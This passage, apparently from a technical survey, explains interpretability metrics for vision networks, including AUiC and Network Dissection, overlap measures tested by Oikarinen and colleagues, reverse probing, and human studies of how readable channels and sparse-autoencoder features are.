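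A single best match can also hide a channel's other meanings. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 is active for both clocks and cauliflowers but would receive one name at most. If the test images contained both in equal amounts, the second meaning would lower the score, because half of the mask would lie outside the matched concept's outlines. If they contained no cauliflowers, the channel could look like a perfect clock detector. The stability score can't detect a meaning missing from the images either.

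The high scores on the Cityscapes classes need the most careful reading, because training the unsupervised bottlenecks favours channels that match the classes. The unmodified PSPNet's final labels overlap the classes with an average IoU of 77.6 per cent, so by the formula above they would have an AUiC of a little under 0.78. A layer can therefore approach this value by containing an early version of those labels. Losch and colleagues observed that the channels at stages 4 and 5 seemed to have the same meanings, with only the outlines becoming sharper. A "car" channel at stage 4 doesn't explain how the network recognises cars, so for someone who wants to know that, a gain from under 0.05 to 0.2 on Broden may be more useful than a gain from 0.05 to 0.6 on the classes.

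AUiC also doesn't measure whether the later layers use a channel for the concept it is named after. Testing this requires an intervention, such as switching off the building channels.

### Judging a description by the strongest images

Drawing outlines takes a lot of work, so many researchers only ask people whether a description fits the images that activate a channel most strongly, as Bau and colleagues did to check the names they gave channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows what this check misses, using an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The channel is active only on the dogs and the cat. The last column of the table gives the alignment mIoU computed over whole images instead of pixels.

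| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU | Alignment mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People who see only the active images can't tell that "animal" is too broad, since it fits all three, and the reverse measure doesn't show that "dog" is too narrow. "Pet" ranks first under both kinds of overlap.

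Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tried, five passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. This result supports the choice of overlap in Network Dissection and AUiC, though Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary rather than sufficient for a sound measure. The result also makes the 2017 human check weaker evidence, because raters could accept a name that was much too general.

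### Reverse probing

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, measure a whole representation instead of single channels, and need labels only for images, not pixels. The usual "probe" is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. They reverse the direction:

1. Compute one activation list per image and sort the lists into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
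2. Label the images with the help of other networks trained to recognise objects, scenes, materials and textures.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from all its labels together.

The score is the mutual information between clusters and labels. With four equally common clusters, for example, the labels provide 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the cluster if they always narrow the choice to two equally likely clusters. Laina and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the classifier's errors on images it hasn't trained on, and normalise the result. Mutual information rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons need to use the same number.

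The reverse probe can recognise combinations of concepts. Suppose a representation has separate clusters for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, arranged so that no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour would do no better than chance, but the reverse probe can still predict the right cluster from "red" and "square". In one real network, two clusters both contained French horns, and the classifier could separate them only once the labels included people.

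Laina and colleagues used the information score to rank networks that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. The order was similar to a ranking by accuracy, but not identical. Among ResNet-50 networks, DINO was more accurate than OBoW with an ordinary linear probe (75.3 against 73.8 per cent), but OBoW had the higher information score (71.5 against 68.7 out of 100). A ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 83.2, but its lead is hard to interpret because the labels used for the score include the ImageNet classes that this network had learned.

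Rotating the layer would not change the reverse probing score, because k-means depends only on distances, which rotation preserves. In Network Dissection, rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent. Reverse probing therefore measures whether a network groups images in ways people can describe, and a layer can score highly even if no single channel is readable.

### Scores checked against human judgement

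Some researchers use no concept labels and instead test whether people can predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The study collected more than 130,000 responses and found that larger models and datasets did not make units easier to understand.

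Such experiments are expensive, and Klindt and colleagues put the cost of this one at $12,000. They replaced the participants with an image-similarity measure, which picks whichever new image looks more like one of the nine strong examples. It agreed with people best in early layers, but even there it scored only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports better agreement for newer automatic measures of how clear a unit is, how many meanings it has and how similar two units are. In user studies, these measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. The correlations were generally higher when newer and more capable models compared the images.

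The human standard also has problems. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-image task but replaced the nine strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, probably because the weak examples helped them rule out an answer. In the original study, participants scored 83 per cent for the ResNet and 80 per cent for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that order, giving about 26 points for the transformer and 23 for the ResNet.

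Colin and colleagues therefore removed the choice between two images. In one task, participants look at strong examples of a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers took the features from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained with labels scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, trained either without such labels or on images with text, scored between 71 and 79.7.

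The gap may partly reflect the choice of features, which were those most important for classifying ImageNet photographs. The correct place to click is also an estimate from a RISE saliency map, although a different saliency method gave broadly the same ranking of models.

Accuracy on other tasks didn't predict how readable a model's features were, but the compactness of their activity did. This supports the old idea of spatial coherence more directly than most of the earlier evidence, because the test measured people's performance. But the comparison included only six models, and the 2023 study had found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how readable the unit was. Sparseness is how much of the activity is zero, which can differ from how compact the rest is.

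Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they understood the features. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last both on the clicking task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.
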